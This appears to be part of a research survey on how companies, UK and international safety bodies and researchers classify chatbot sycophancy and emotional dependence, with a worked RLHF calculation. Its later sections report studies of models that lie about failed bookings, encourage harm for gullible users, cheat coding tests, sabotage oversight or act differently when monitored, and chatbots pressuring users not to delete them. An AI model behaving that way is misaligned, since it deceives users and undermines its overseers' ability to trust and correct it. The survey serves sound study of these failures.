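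The share of unacceptable replies fell by about 95% on the automated test, but other measurements showed smaller improvements. OpenAI estimated a fall of about 80% in ordinary use, where it thought such conversations were very rare. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o on difficult conversations found 42% fewer undesirable answers about emotional reliance, which suggests that many poor answers remained. These figures are not directly comparable, because they come from different conversations and the clinicians' comparison used an older model.

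Two clinicians judging the same reply agreed on whether it was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time across the three areas OpenAI studied. OpenAI gave no separate figure for emotional reliance. If half of the replies were acceptable, two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time, so the clinicians' agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect. A score of 97% therefore shows that a model follows OpenAI's rules closely, but experts would dispute how those rules apply to many individual replies.

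The change in classification is clearest in OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, which reports emotional reliance under "Disallowed Content" in a table of 13 categories that also includes hate, extremism and sexual content involving minors. Fourteen months earlier, OpenAI had discussed the same harm alongside medical knowledge and minority languages.

The new format classifies each reply as breaking a rule or not. This made the harm easy to add to existing tests, but it left out the isolation that develops between conversations, which Weidinger and colleagues had warned about. Grading one reply can show whether a chatbot discourages the Saturday meeting, but not whether the woman went.

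Sycophancy is not one of the 13 categories. OpenAI had dealt with it separately in the GPT-5 system card of August 2025, which described a sycophancy score that the company had also used as a reward in training. OpenAI thus treated sycophancy as a behaviour to train away and dependence as a kind of forbidden content. Companionship as such never became a test category, since OpenAI's taxonomy allowed for healthy engagement with the model.

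### From forbidden replies to good ones

Sixteen days later, OpenAI applied the new test to its next models, GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking. The company described Instant as more conversational than its earlier chat model, while Thinking spends longer on difficult questions. OpenAI reported that both did slightly worse than their immediate predecessors on the emotional reliance test. Early measurements from real users suggested that Instant had become worse (with low statistical confidence) and that Thinking had improved (with high confidence).

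OpenAI published these results, promised to investigate, and released both models. A slight decline on a deliberately difficult test may well be too small to justify stopping a launch, particularly as Instant still did better than the August version of GPT-5. But OpenAI did not say how low a score would have to be to stop one. In the same document, it treated GPT-5.1 as "High" risk for biological and chemical weapons, a rating that requires safeguards before release. OpenAI now measured emotional reliance as a safety issue too, but had no equivalent rule for it.

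Some later safeguards were outside the model. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported on the parental controls the company had introduced in September 2025 and announced a "trusted contact" feature for adults.

The tests also began to cover less extreme conversations. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench*, published on 23 September 2026 and filed under "Publication", presented an open set of test conversations developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts. OpenAI said most earlier tests had focused on emergencies, and it meant the new one to cover many kinds of realistic conversation. Its examples of why people turn to AI included everyday stress, a difficult relationship and support for someone they care about, so the café conversation would fit easily. OpenAI said it wanted answers to show practical judgment and respect for people's ability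 to decide for themselves, so a reply could be poor even if it broke no rule.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) changed in the same direction. It matters here partly because OpenAI had chosen to address persuasion through it. The October 2025 version rules out using OpenAI's models for manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy", and the company had just added that a model should support and respect users' real-world relationships. The document describes intended behaviour, however, and OpenAI acknowledged that its models did not yet fully follow it.

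A year later, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values and filed the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, under "Safety". One of the values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. In 2024, Gabriel and colleagues had based their ethical objection to dependence on a similar concern for autonomy.

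The new Spec also contains a more general version of the lesson from GPT-4o. OpenAI warns that a model fails its users if it "optimizes for immediate approval", in a passage quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). The model should consider how someone might feel after learning more or thinking longer, but it should not decide for them what they "really" want, because that would be paternalistic. A chatbot that followed this advice would remind the woman that her oldest friend has doubts worth hearing, then leave the decision about the café to her.

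Mowshowitz thought the new document was similar in practice to the old one, and regretted that OpenAI had removed a section telling the model to love humanity as part of what it called style guidance. If that is right, the update changed how OpenAI explained its rules more than the rules themselves. But by October 2026 the company was using the same terms to describe a chatbot that flatters a lonely user and a powerful system that might misunderstand its instructions.

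### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic's researchers had studied sycophancy as an alignment problem since 2022, so the company had less need to move it into safety. Its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, published in May 2025, included sycophancy toward users in its alignment assessment, along with hidden goals, sabotage of safeguards and attempts to manipulate users' views. Anthropic used separate tests for dangerous capabilities, such as help with weapons, to decide which of its formal security levels a model required, and it set no such threshold for sycophancy.

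Anthropic first studied companionship as a question of how people used its product. *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (June 2025) found that companionship made up a very small part of conversations with Claude, which the company had not designed for that purpose. *Protecting the Well-Being of Our Users* (December 2025) discussed sycophancy together with suicide and self-harm. Anthropic had begun to present sycophancy, an alignment problem, as a matter of users' welfare as well, while OpenAI had brought a social concern into its safety tests.

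*Who's in Charge?* (January 2026) connected these subjects more closely. Mrinank Sharma, who had led the 2023 study of sycophancy, wrote it with Miles McCain and two colleagues. They used an automated method to examine about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs of "disempowerment". A conversation showed such signs if it might distort a person's beliefs, replace their value judgments, or lead them to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare. Flattery was one way beliefs became distorted. The study treated attachment and dependence as factors that made disempowerment more likely, rather than as forms of it.

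The word "disempowerment" was already used in AI safety. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the study, had earlier helped write a paper on how humanity might gradually lose control of its institutions to AI. Applying the same word to one person's conversation suggests that the two harms have something in common, but the study measured only the harm in individual conversations.

Google DeepMind went furthest in treating influence over people as a frontier risk. In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, DeepMind added "harmful manipulation" to its Frontier Safety Framework, which sets out the capabilities that call for special precautions. The new threshold concerns models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing severe large-scale harm.

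The two companies had considered much the same capability and reached opposite conclusions, but their disagreement did not extend to ordinary flattery or attachment. DeepMind's threshold covers misuse, so it assumes a person or group with a harmful purpose. In the café conversation, nobody intends harm, and one person's job, savings and friendship are at stake. A model could flatter and isolate many users in this way without coming near the threshold.

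OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have begun to accept the same outside test, at least for mental health crises. In August 2026, Transluce, an independent research organisation, published an evaluation that simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users experiencing suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised information about how people seek mental health support from their chatbots. All three companies gave Transluce special access to study how their consumer apps differ from the versions that outside testers normally use.

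The companies do not clearly separate frontier safety from product safety in their documents, so some entries in the last column below are judgment calls.

| Company | Document | Date | Harm | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o system card | August 2024 | Persuasion | Frontier safety |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o system card | August 2024 | Emotional reliance | Neither (societal impact) |
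| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | April 2025 | Persuasion | Removed from frontier safety; left to rules on use and behaviour |
| OpenAI | Second account of the GPT-4o update | May 2025 | Sycophancy | Product safety |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 system card | May 2025 | Sycophancy | Neither (alignment assessment, no threshold) |
| Anthropic | Study of support and companionship | June 2025 | Companionship | Neither (research on use) |
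| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | September 2025 | Harmful manipulation | Frontier safety |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 system card addendum | October 2025 | Emotional reliance | Product safety |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1 system card addendum | November 2025 | Emotional reliance | Product safety |
| Anthropic | Post on users' wellbeing | December 2025 | Sycophancy; suicide and self-harm | Product safety |
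| Anthropic | *Who's in Charge?* | January 2026 | Disempowerment | Neither (research) |
| OpenAI | MentalHealthBench | September 2026 | Poor answers in mental health conversations | Product safety |
| OpenAI | Model Spec | October 2026 | Seeking approval; weakening human agency | Neither (general rules of behaviour) |

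## How official risk reports and government institutes classify them

Official reports on AI risk have mentioned flattery and companion chatbots since 2023, but at first mainly as ways AI might mislead or manipulate people. By early 2026, British and international reports treated emotional dependence as a separate risk. The bodies behind these reports had meanwhile stopped studying bias, which had been a central concern of AI ethics. None of the texts discussed here has the force of law.

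### The first summit and the AI Safety Institute

The UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper written for the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, sorted risks into societal harms, misuse and loss of control. It listed sycophancy under societal harms, as one of the ways AI could make public information worse. It warned that a flattering model might promote "skewed or radical views" and so lead people into crime or other harmful behaviour.

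The paper discussed a companion chatbot under loss of control. It listed the chatbot, which was built on GPT-3 and quickly won its users' trust, as an early sign that AI systems could manipulate people. One user claimed to be "happily retired from human relationships". Another sign was the finding by Perez and colleagues that larger models more often repeat a user's views.

The UK government cited the case of the user who had given up on people to show that a system could later exploit such intimacy. Someone worried about dependence would say that the user had perhaps already been harmed. One person's remark is also thin evidence about companion chatbots in general.

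The UK government launched its AI Safety Institute at the summit, with a broader idea of safety. Its paper *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out the "safety-relevant properties" the institute would test for, including capabilities that might worsen societal harms such as psychological impacts, manipulation and persuasion, biased outputs and systemic discrimination. The paper was a research plan, so it gave no evidence that chatbots had psychological effects, and it did not mention companion chatbots.

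The AI Safety Institute (2024) described its approach to testing the following February. Christopher Summerfield, a neuroscientist at Oxford, would lead work on societal impacts, including how people are affected by talking to AI systems. In an early experiment related to companionship, researchers invented profiles of teenagers and had a language model give them career advice as a "friend", as existing apps do. For a teenager who liked French and history, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93% of the time if the parents were affluent and 13% of the time if they were less affluent. It usually suggested that the teenager with less affluent parents become a historian.

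The experiment used the friendship only as a setting for measuring bias and didn't examine how having such a friend might affect a teenager. But the institute said it would next concentrate on "psychological and epistemic impacts", meaning effects on people's minds and on what they believe. By October 2024, its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (now online under the body's later name, the AI Security Institute) had given two examples of psychological risk: whether a model could manipulate people's beliefs, and whether its advice was safe and beneficial.

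### From "safety" to "security"

On 14 February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said its work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

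These assurances are hard to reconcile with the institute's first fifteen months. Its founding paper put both safety and security in scope and listed bias among the things to test, and the career-advice experiment tested for bias. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) wrote that other programmes in the department would deal with bias. He also warned that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them, so loss of control remained part of the institute's work. Neither document mentioned psychological impacts, companions or dependence.

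That work continued under the heading "Human Influence", which the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* listed in May 2025 as one of six areas of risk, alongside cyber misuse and autonomous systems. The area covered AI "being used to manipulate, persuade, deceive, or imperceptibly influence humans". Most of this wording suggests deliberate use, although imperceptible influence could include unintended flattery. The institute said it chose areas for their potential to cause severe and widespread harm and to threaten national security, a standard that one person's attachment to a chatbot would not meet.

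*Mapping the Parasocial AI Market*, an outside paper published in July 2025, argued that the AI Security Institute should go further by monitoring the market for AI companions and considering whether existing regulation covered them adequately. In December 2025, the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave "Emotional dependence" its own heading under societal impacts. The institute said it studied social effects closely tied to progress in AI capabilities and left aside more diffuse economic and environmental effects.

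The report's firmest evidence is a survey of 2,028 people chosen to match the UK census. In the past year, 33% had used AI for emotional purposes, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. The report's summary gives the first figure as "over a third", which is slightly too high. The survey's figures cover companionship, emotional support and social interaction together. They do not measure dependence, since the 33% includes people who asked a chatbot for comfort only once that year.

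The evidence on dependence came from a Reddit forum for users of Character.AI, a service that offers chatbot characters. The AI Security Institute studied what happened there when the service failed. The forum had about 2.5 million users and normally received around 33 posts an hour. During one outage in June, that rose to more than 30 times the average, or roughly 1,000 an hour. Many posts described anxiety, restlessness, lost sleep or neglected responsibilities, which the institute compared to symptoms of withdrawal.

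An outage is a useful natural experiment because it takes the chatbot away from everyone at once, whether or not they wanted to stop using it. But people also complain when a game or a messaging service fails, and the report doesn't compare those reactions. Those who posted were a tiny and probably unusual fraction of the forum's users. The institute had also run large randomised trials, which could have shown more about cause and effect, but this part of the report doesn't include their results.

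By 2026 the AI Security Institute described the subject in broader terms. One of its job advertisements said that the Human Influence team looked for risks to "human agency and wellbeing", and that its topics included sycophancy and anthropomorphism. The institute now summarises the team's question as how AI could influence people's views and "reduce individual autonomy". Neither description requires a malicious user or a threat to national security.

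The subject is still a small part of what the AI Security Institute publishes. Its *Updates on AISI's work* lists about 40 posts between February and October 2026, most of them on cyberattacks, the behaviour of AI agents and testing methods. Two appeared under Human Influence. In April, the institute reported that the way a user phrases a message affects how sycophantic the reply is. In June, it introduced a test of whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked.

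### The International AI Safety Reports

The countries at Bletchley also agreed to support a shared review of the science, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The review's first full report, the *International AI Safety Report*, came out in January 2025. It had sections on the manipulation of public opinion, bias, privacy and copyright, among other subjects, but none on human autonomy or AI companions.

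The second report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026, is narrower because it covers only "emerging risks", defined as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but adds a section called "Risks to human autonomy", which discusses emotional dependence and AI companions at some length.

Dependence fits awkwardly in a report about frontier AI because it doesn't require a frontier model. The companion in the 2023 discussion paper ran on GPT-3, and people confided in ELIZA in the 1960s. But Bengio and colleagues also chose subjects based on where policymakers most need help, which they said is where scientific understanding is weakest. Companion chatbots meet this criterion much more easily, because tens of millions of people use them and few studies have followed users for long.

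The report describes autonomy as a capacity for self-rule. People have it if their values are their own and they can act on them, both of which require some ability to reason and to regulate oneself. Bengio and colleagues discuss emotional dependence under "Self-regulation and wellbeing" and describe it as involving intense need and craving, unhealthy submission and self-deception. The reasoning is close to that of Gabriel and colleagues, but it now appears in a safety report backed by more than 30 countries and international organisations.

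Sycophancy appears later in the same section, under "Information environments". The report defines it as giving answers that match a user's stated preferences rather than the facts, and says these answers can impair people's decisions. This definition fits a wrong arithmetic answer better than praise for a café. The section does not connect flattery with dependence.

The chapter on managing risk describes a related finding from researchers who trained language models to sound warmer. The warmer models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored almost the same on standard tests as more reliable models. Bengio and colleagues used this finding to show that testing before release can miss harmful behaviour, much as OpenAI had found with GPT-4o.

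The report calls the evidence about the psychological effects of AI companions "early-stage and mixed". Some studies link heavy use to loneliness, emotional dependence and less contact with other people. Others find that chatbots reduce loneliness, or that they have no measurable effect on dependence or social health. The report's summary says only that a small share of companion users show increased loneliness and reduced social engagement, which could be read as an effect of the chatbots. The full section adds that existing vulnerabilities tend to drive heavier use, so some people may use companions heavily because they were already lonely.

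To gauge the size of the problem, the report relies on OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment. That would be about a million people, based on the roughly 700 million weekly users the report assumes elsewhere. People can quote either the tiny percentage or the large number of users to suit their argument. Both figures depend on OpenAI's own method of detecting attachment, which is hard for outside researchers to check because they have little access to the conversations.

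Bengio and colleagues also considered whether small losses of autonomy among very many people could add up to a crisis for society, which would make dependence a matter of frontier safety. They judged this "highly speculative" and said that nobody yet had methods for detecting it. The report therefore supports studying dependence as an AI risk but gives little support to ranking it with weapons or loss of control.

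### The European code and the Chinese framework

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide that companies can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its chapter on safety and security applies only to the most advanced models. Companies that sign it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and "harmful manipulation".

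The code defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised messages. It emphasises influence that builds up over a long conversation without the person noticing, which is how a companion chatbot might work. But dependence alone involves no strategy, so it does not meet the definition. It also falls outside the harmful manipulation threshold that Google DeepMind adopted two months after the code appeared. The code would apply if a political group used a popular companion app to change how the app's users vote, and the users' attachment would make the manipulation effective.

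Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to public health and fundamental rights. A company could therefore assess dependence under one of those headings, but only if it expected harm on a large scale.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which the country's cybersecurity standards committee released in September 2025, warns that products designed for human-like interaction can make users emotionally dependent and so influence their behaviour. The first version, from 2024, did not include this warning. The framework lists risks and remedies without citing studies, so it shows what worried Chinese officials but not how common they believed the harm to be.

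The framework, a safety document, lists dependence as an ethical risk. Its first version had already listed the possible loss of human control over AI as an ethical risk, so the division between AI ethics and AI safety described earlier does not apply to Chinese policy. The British distinction between safety and security does not apply either, because Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both, as in the terms for food safety and national security. A Chinese ministry could not have announced a change of focus by replacing "safety" with "security", as Kyle did.

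### Which texts widened safety

The British founding paper of 2023 defined safety broadly, and the Chinese framework broadened it further by adding dependence. The European code is narrower, since it requires companies to assess only a few kinds of severe harm in every case. The announcement that renamed the British institute also narrowed the meaning of safety, but the institute's later research on emotional use widened it again. The second *International AI Safety Report* narrowed the meaning in some respects and widened it in others.

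Fearnley and Habli (2025) argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the idea of safety in AI has expanded horizontally, to new kinds of harm such as systemic injustice, and vertically, to less severe harms such as those to mental wellbeing. British and international bodies have since reversed part of the horizontal expansion while continuing the vertical one. Their official safety work still covers dependence but no longer covers bias, although both had been subjects for AI ethics.

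## The view that flattery and dependence are alignment failures

Some researchers connect flattery with dependence, which the second *International AI Safety Report* does not do. They argue that developers train chatbots to win people's approval, and that a chatbot can do this in ways that are bad for those people. On this view, the praise for the café plan and the evening without the friend both come from a misaligned system, and the same fault could lead a more capable system to behave much worse. The argument is strong for flattery but weaker for dependence, and the link to worse behavior is still uncertain.

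### Satisfying preferences that the chatbot shaped

Alignment researchers usually assume that people's preferences exist before they use a system and stay the same while they use it. A developer can then specify what people want and use their feedback to check whether the system provides it. Kirk and colleagues think this assumption fails once people form relationships with chatbots. Someone who talks to a chatbot every day may come to want different things, and may judge its answers more kindly because she likes it. The chatbot then influences both what the developer is trying to provide and the feedback used to check it.

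Suppose the woman with the café plan talks to the chatbot every evening for six months. At first she wanted to open a café and keep her friend. Now she mostly wants to be left alone with the chatbot. It gives her that, and she rates every conversation highly. If alignment meant satisfying a user's preferences, this chatbot would be perfectly aligned. Kirk and colleagues' argument implies that satisfying these preferences is no evidence of alignment, because the chatbot helped to create them.

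One name for this failure is "social reward hacking". In ordinary reward hacking, a cleaning robot might knock over vases so that it has more mess to clean up. In the social version, an AI system uses social cues to shape what people want and believe, gaining short-term rewards such as high ratings or longer conversations in ways that harm their wellbeing. Examples include flattery and emotional pressure to stay, as when Replika chatbots tried to dissuade users from deleting the app.

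This second example connects companionship with corrigibility, an old concern in AI safety. A system is corrigible if people can modify it or shut it down without it resisting. A companion chatbot might stay on without resisting, because its users may be too attached to switch it off.

Friends, teachers and novels also change what people want, and a chatbot that pushed the woman toward her friend would be shaping her preferences too. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a reliable way to separate legitimate change from undue influence. They pose three dilemmas: how to weigh a person's immediate wishes against her long-term good, how she can keep making her own choices while a chatbot influences them, and how to balance the chatbot's company with other people's. A developer would have to settle these questions before training a model on the answers.

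### Affective safety

Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2026), in *Affective AI Safety*, proposed a separate category for such harms. Affective safety covers risks that would not exist, or would take a fundamentally different form, if people had no emotions. A system is affectively unsafe if, even in normal use, it causes harm by tracking, optimising for or influencing people's emotions. Besides chatbots, the category includes video recommendations and software that guesses emotions from faces.

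The paper describes three types of harm. Affective self-alienation occurs when a person's emotional responses gradually come to reflect the system's influence more than their own values and history. Fairness and bias harms occur when systems persistently misread the emotions of particular groups, for example by attributing anger to Black people. Relational harms include one-sided attachment, a declining tolerance for the friction of human relationships, and losses to other people, such as the friend in the café example, who may lose a great deal without ever having used the chatbot.

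Tests of single replies miss much of this. Suggesting a quiet evening with the menu once is harmless, but after forty such evenings the friendship may be over, even though a grader would find little to object to in any single reply. Training has the same weakness, because raters judge individual replies. Asking users would help only partly, since a person whose feelings have changed slowly may not see the change as a loss. Ifländer and colleagues therefore want tests that cover many turns, along with measures of dependency and lost autonomy, which they say the field lacks.

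*Affective AI Safety* supports calling dependence a safety problem more clearly than it supports calling it an alignment failure. According to the paper, affective harms arise even in systems that are "otherwise aligned". It treats Kirk and colleagues' proposal as a theory of how systems should treat users, whereas its own question is which emotional effects should be impermissible. Whether dependence counts as an alignment failure depends largely on how alignment is defined. A companion that isolates its user is misaligned if alignment includes what is good for her, but it may be aligned with the intentions of a company that wants her to keep talking.

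The paper is a taxonomy and reports no experiments of its own. Its definition of "unsafe" requires harm, so the definition cannot settle whether a particular attachment is harmful.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

The argument is most precise for flattery. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) worked out when reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a model more sycophantic. Their equations show how a small bias among raters can become a large bias in a chatbot.

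Suppose raters compare a flattering reply about the café with a frank one and prefer the flattering reply 55% of the time. Developers often convert such choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(flattering reply preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₀)).

Here r₁ is the score of the flattering reply and r₀ that of the frank one. Solving for the difference gives

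r₁ − r₀ = ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20.

The developer then trains the chatbot to earn high scores, minus a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. The penalty is a coefficient, λ, multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. If training finds the best possible balance, then

odds of flattery after training = odds before training × e^((r₁ − r₀) / λ).

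With λ = 0.1, the multiplier is e^(0.20 / 0.1), or about 7.4. A chatbot that flattered in half of its replies had 1 to 1 odds of flattering. Its odds are now 7.4 to 1, so it flatters in 7.4 / 8.4, or about 88%, of its replies.

| KL penalty (λ) | Odds multiplied by | Flattery after training, from 50% | Flattery after training, from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 55% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 88% | 45% |
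| 0.05 | 55 | 98% | 86% |

With a penalty of 1, a chatbot that flattered in 50% of its replies before training ends up flattering exactly as often as raters preferred the flattering reply. With a weaker penalty, it flatters far more often than that, because training favours the higher-scoring reply even when the margin is small.

The calculation assumes that the raters' choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, that the developer has enough data to learn the scores exactly, and that training reaches the ideal result. It also assumes only two possible replies and no other source of reward. Real training meets these conditions only roughly. OpenAI's GPT-4o update, for example, combined several reward signals. The original model must also flatter at least occasionally, because odds of zero stay at zero when multiplied.

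Raters can also prefer frankness. If 55% of them chose the frank reply, the same training would reduce flattery from 50% to 12%. To find out whether real reward models favor agreement or correction, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

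They then had a chatbot write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. This increased sycophancy on the questions where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others, so training on ratings makes flattery worse in some conversations and better in others. The experiment used questions with right answers, which raters can reward, and did not cover advice about cafés, where a rater has less reason to prefer the frank reply.

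Shapira and colleagues also suspect that models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote the message also rates the answer, as with ChatGPT's thumbs buttons. They did not test this, but in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model on the hearts that real users gave to replies from Meta's chatbot. They chose hearts over thumbs-up ratings partly because hearts were more closely associated with new users still being active in their second week.

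When Han and colleagues gave predicted hearts a weight of 0.3 in training, alongside 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, the chatbot received 28% more hearts in a live test. Its tone became more positive and "bubbly", but its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. Pushing too hard for hearts could also produce repeated farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The study shows that training on users' approval can change a chatbot's manner in ways its developers did not want, though it did not measure sycophancy or dependence. Han and colleagues nevertheless suggested using predicted hearts, together with other checks, to block the release of models that users would like less, which could count against a model for being frank.

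If flattery comes from the reward, developers can try to correct the reward. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting points from replies that endorse a user's false belief. In the café example, subtracting 0.20 points from the flattering reply would cancel its advantage and leave flattery at its original 50%. They have not tested their penalty in training. It also requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is hard when a reply is merely tactful.

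Correcting raters' bias might not be enough to prevent sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes sycophantic agreement emerging from seemingly neutral preference data.

### From pleasing users to manipulating them

The wider claim is that flattery and more serious misconduct share a cause. The modest version is that rewarding a model for winning approval can produce both, while the stronger version is that a model that has learned to flatter will go on to do worse things it was never rewarded for.

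Carson Denison and colleagues tested the stronger form in 2024. They trained models on a series of tasks that began with sycophancy, to see whether the models would progress to reward tampering, which means interfering with the process that scores them. Some did, which showed that the progression was possible. But Williams, Carroll and colleagues pointed out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) that it took a carefully designed series of tasks and happened only very rarely.

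Williams and colleagues used a training method closer to commercial practice. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta chatbot already trained for safety, and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one of the four settings, some users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful. In another, users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed and they could not see the error. The third setting involved advice on risky choices, and the fourth involved political questions.

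Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use, theft and violence, while the booking chatbot claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. For the therapy chatbot, the researchers then made only 2% of users "gameable", meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement. These users' profiles suggested that they were gullible or relied too much on the chatbot. The model learned to give them harmful encouragement and behaved properly with the other 98%. It scored no worse on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity than before training.

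Attempts to prevent the harm had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples to the training data helped little, even when they made up 75% of it. When another model filtered out harmful conversations, the booking chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

These results support the modest form of the claim, since the same kind of training produced extreme agreement, lies and manipulation. They also give some support to the stronger form, because harmful behaviour learned in one setting often carried over to others. But the researchers designed the simulated users to reward harmful replies, and they described the setting with risky choices as unrealistic. The experiment shows what a chatbot can learn from bad feedback but provides little evidence about how often real users give such feedback.

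### Tests of a shared cause since 2025

The best recent evidence for the stronger form comes from programming. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family that learned to cheat on coding tests during reinforcement learning. The model also became more deceptive about its use of tools and more inclined to sabotage oversight, while a comparison model improved on both measures. This would be relevant to flattery if flattery is the same kind of behaviour, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) does classify sycophancy as a major form of reward hacking.

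However, the same training can affect sycophancy and reward hacking in opposite ways. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) found that methods for making a model's behaviour more consistent reliably reduced reward hacking but increased sycophancy. This is probably because the sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, which such training reinforces, whereas attempts at reward hacking varied widely.

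Models can also become more sycophantic without becoming more dangerous in other respects. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) retrained five models on conversations rewritten in a warmer tone. Their error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points, and by 11 points when the user stated a false belief. (The average is below the range that the *International AI Safety Report* cited from the paper's abstract.) Yet the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. The experiment did not involve raters choosing flattery over frankness, so a warm manner alone can make a model more sycophantic.

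In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment*, Baek, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the link more directly. They trained models on examples of sycophancy and then measured untruthful answers, help with harmful requests, willingness to lie and hostility to human values. The increases were all below 5 percentage points. This counts against the stronger form of the claim, though a model may learn something different from copying sycophantic examples than from pursuing approval.

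Baek and colleagues suggest another reason for safety researchers to care about flattery. Models sometimes behave better when they seem to be under observation, and researchers often interpret this as scheming. It may instead be sycophancy, with the model doing what it expects the researchers want. When the team examined one model's internal activity, features associated with ratings increased by 75% under monitoring, compared with 7% for features associated with getting caught. Cotra had distinguished sycophants from schemers in theory, but Baek and colleagues concluded that current methods could not distinguish them in these tests.

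Flattery seems to consist of separate behaviours. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* found one pattern of internal activity for agreeing with false claims and another for praising the user, and showed that either could be strengthened with little effect on the other. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) treats explicit praise and subtler face-saving as expressions of one tendency to flatter and affirm. The two accounts are compatible, because a model could learn several habits from the same ratings. But a developer who stops a chatbot from accepting bad arithmetic may still have one that overpraises users' business plans.

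By August 2026, researchers had begun to automate the search for remedies. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten failures to reduce, including sycophancy, deception, reward hacking and social bias. The agents proposed training methods, tried them on small open models and saw the scores, but not the test questions. For every failure, the best method also improved results on a further test the agents did not know about. But on sycophancy, the full system closed only 23% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score in one run and 29% in another.

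Chen and colleagues mostly worked on the failures one at a time, with different methods and several models, so they did not test for a common cause. They also warned that reducing one failure can worsen another. When they had an agent work on all ten together in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they rejected any method that made one failure significantly worse. Their work shows that sycophancy can be treated as a measurable engineering fault, but only in the sense of giving in to a user's stated belief. That definition excludes flattery about a café, and dependence was not among the ten failures.

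### Unequal harms, and dependence without a training fault

The main objection is that a shared cause would not make the harms equally serious. Someone who gets bad advice about a café may lose her savings and a friend, whereas the AI systems in Cotra's examples release pathogens. A company deciding whether to delay a launch needs to know how much harm a fault could do, which it cannot learn from the term "alignment failure".

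Defenders of the alignment view can reply that "alignment failure" describes a kind of fault, regardless of severity. Flattery might also be an early warning, because it appears in ordinary conversations long before a powerful system does anything irreversible. But this warning is useful only if more flattery predicts more serious misconduct, and the experiments by Ibrahim and Baek and their colleagues found little sign of that.

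Dependence raises a further problem because it can develop without any fault in training. People confided in ELIZA even though no rater had shaped its simple rules. A modern companion could be frank with the woman about the café and encourage her to see her friend on Saturday, and she might still come to depend on it because it is patient and always available.

Calling this an alignment failure means arguing that a system that was good for the user would act to prevent the attachment. Kirk and colleagues mention one possibility, building in "friction" that discourages people from turning to the AI too readily. A company could add such friction with a daily time limit, without retraining the model.

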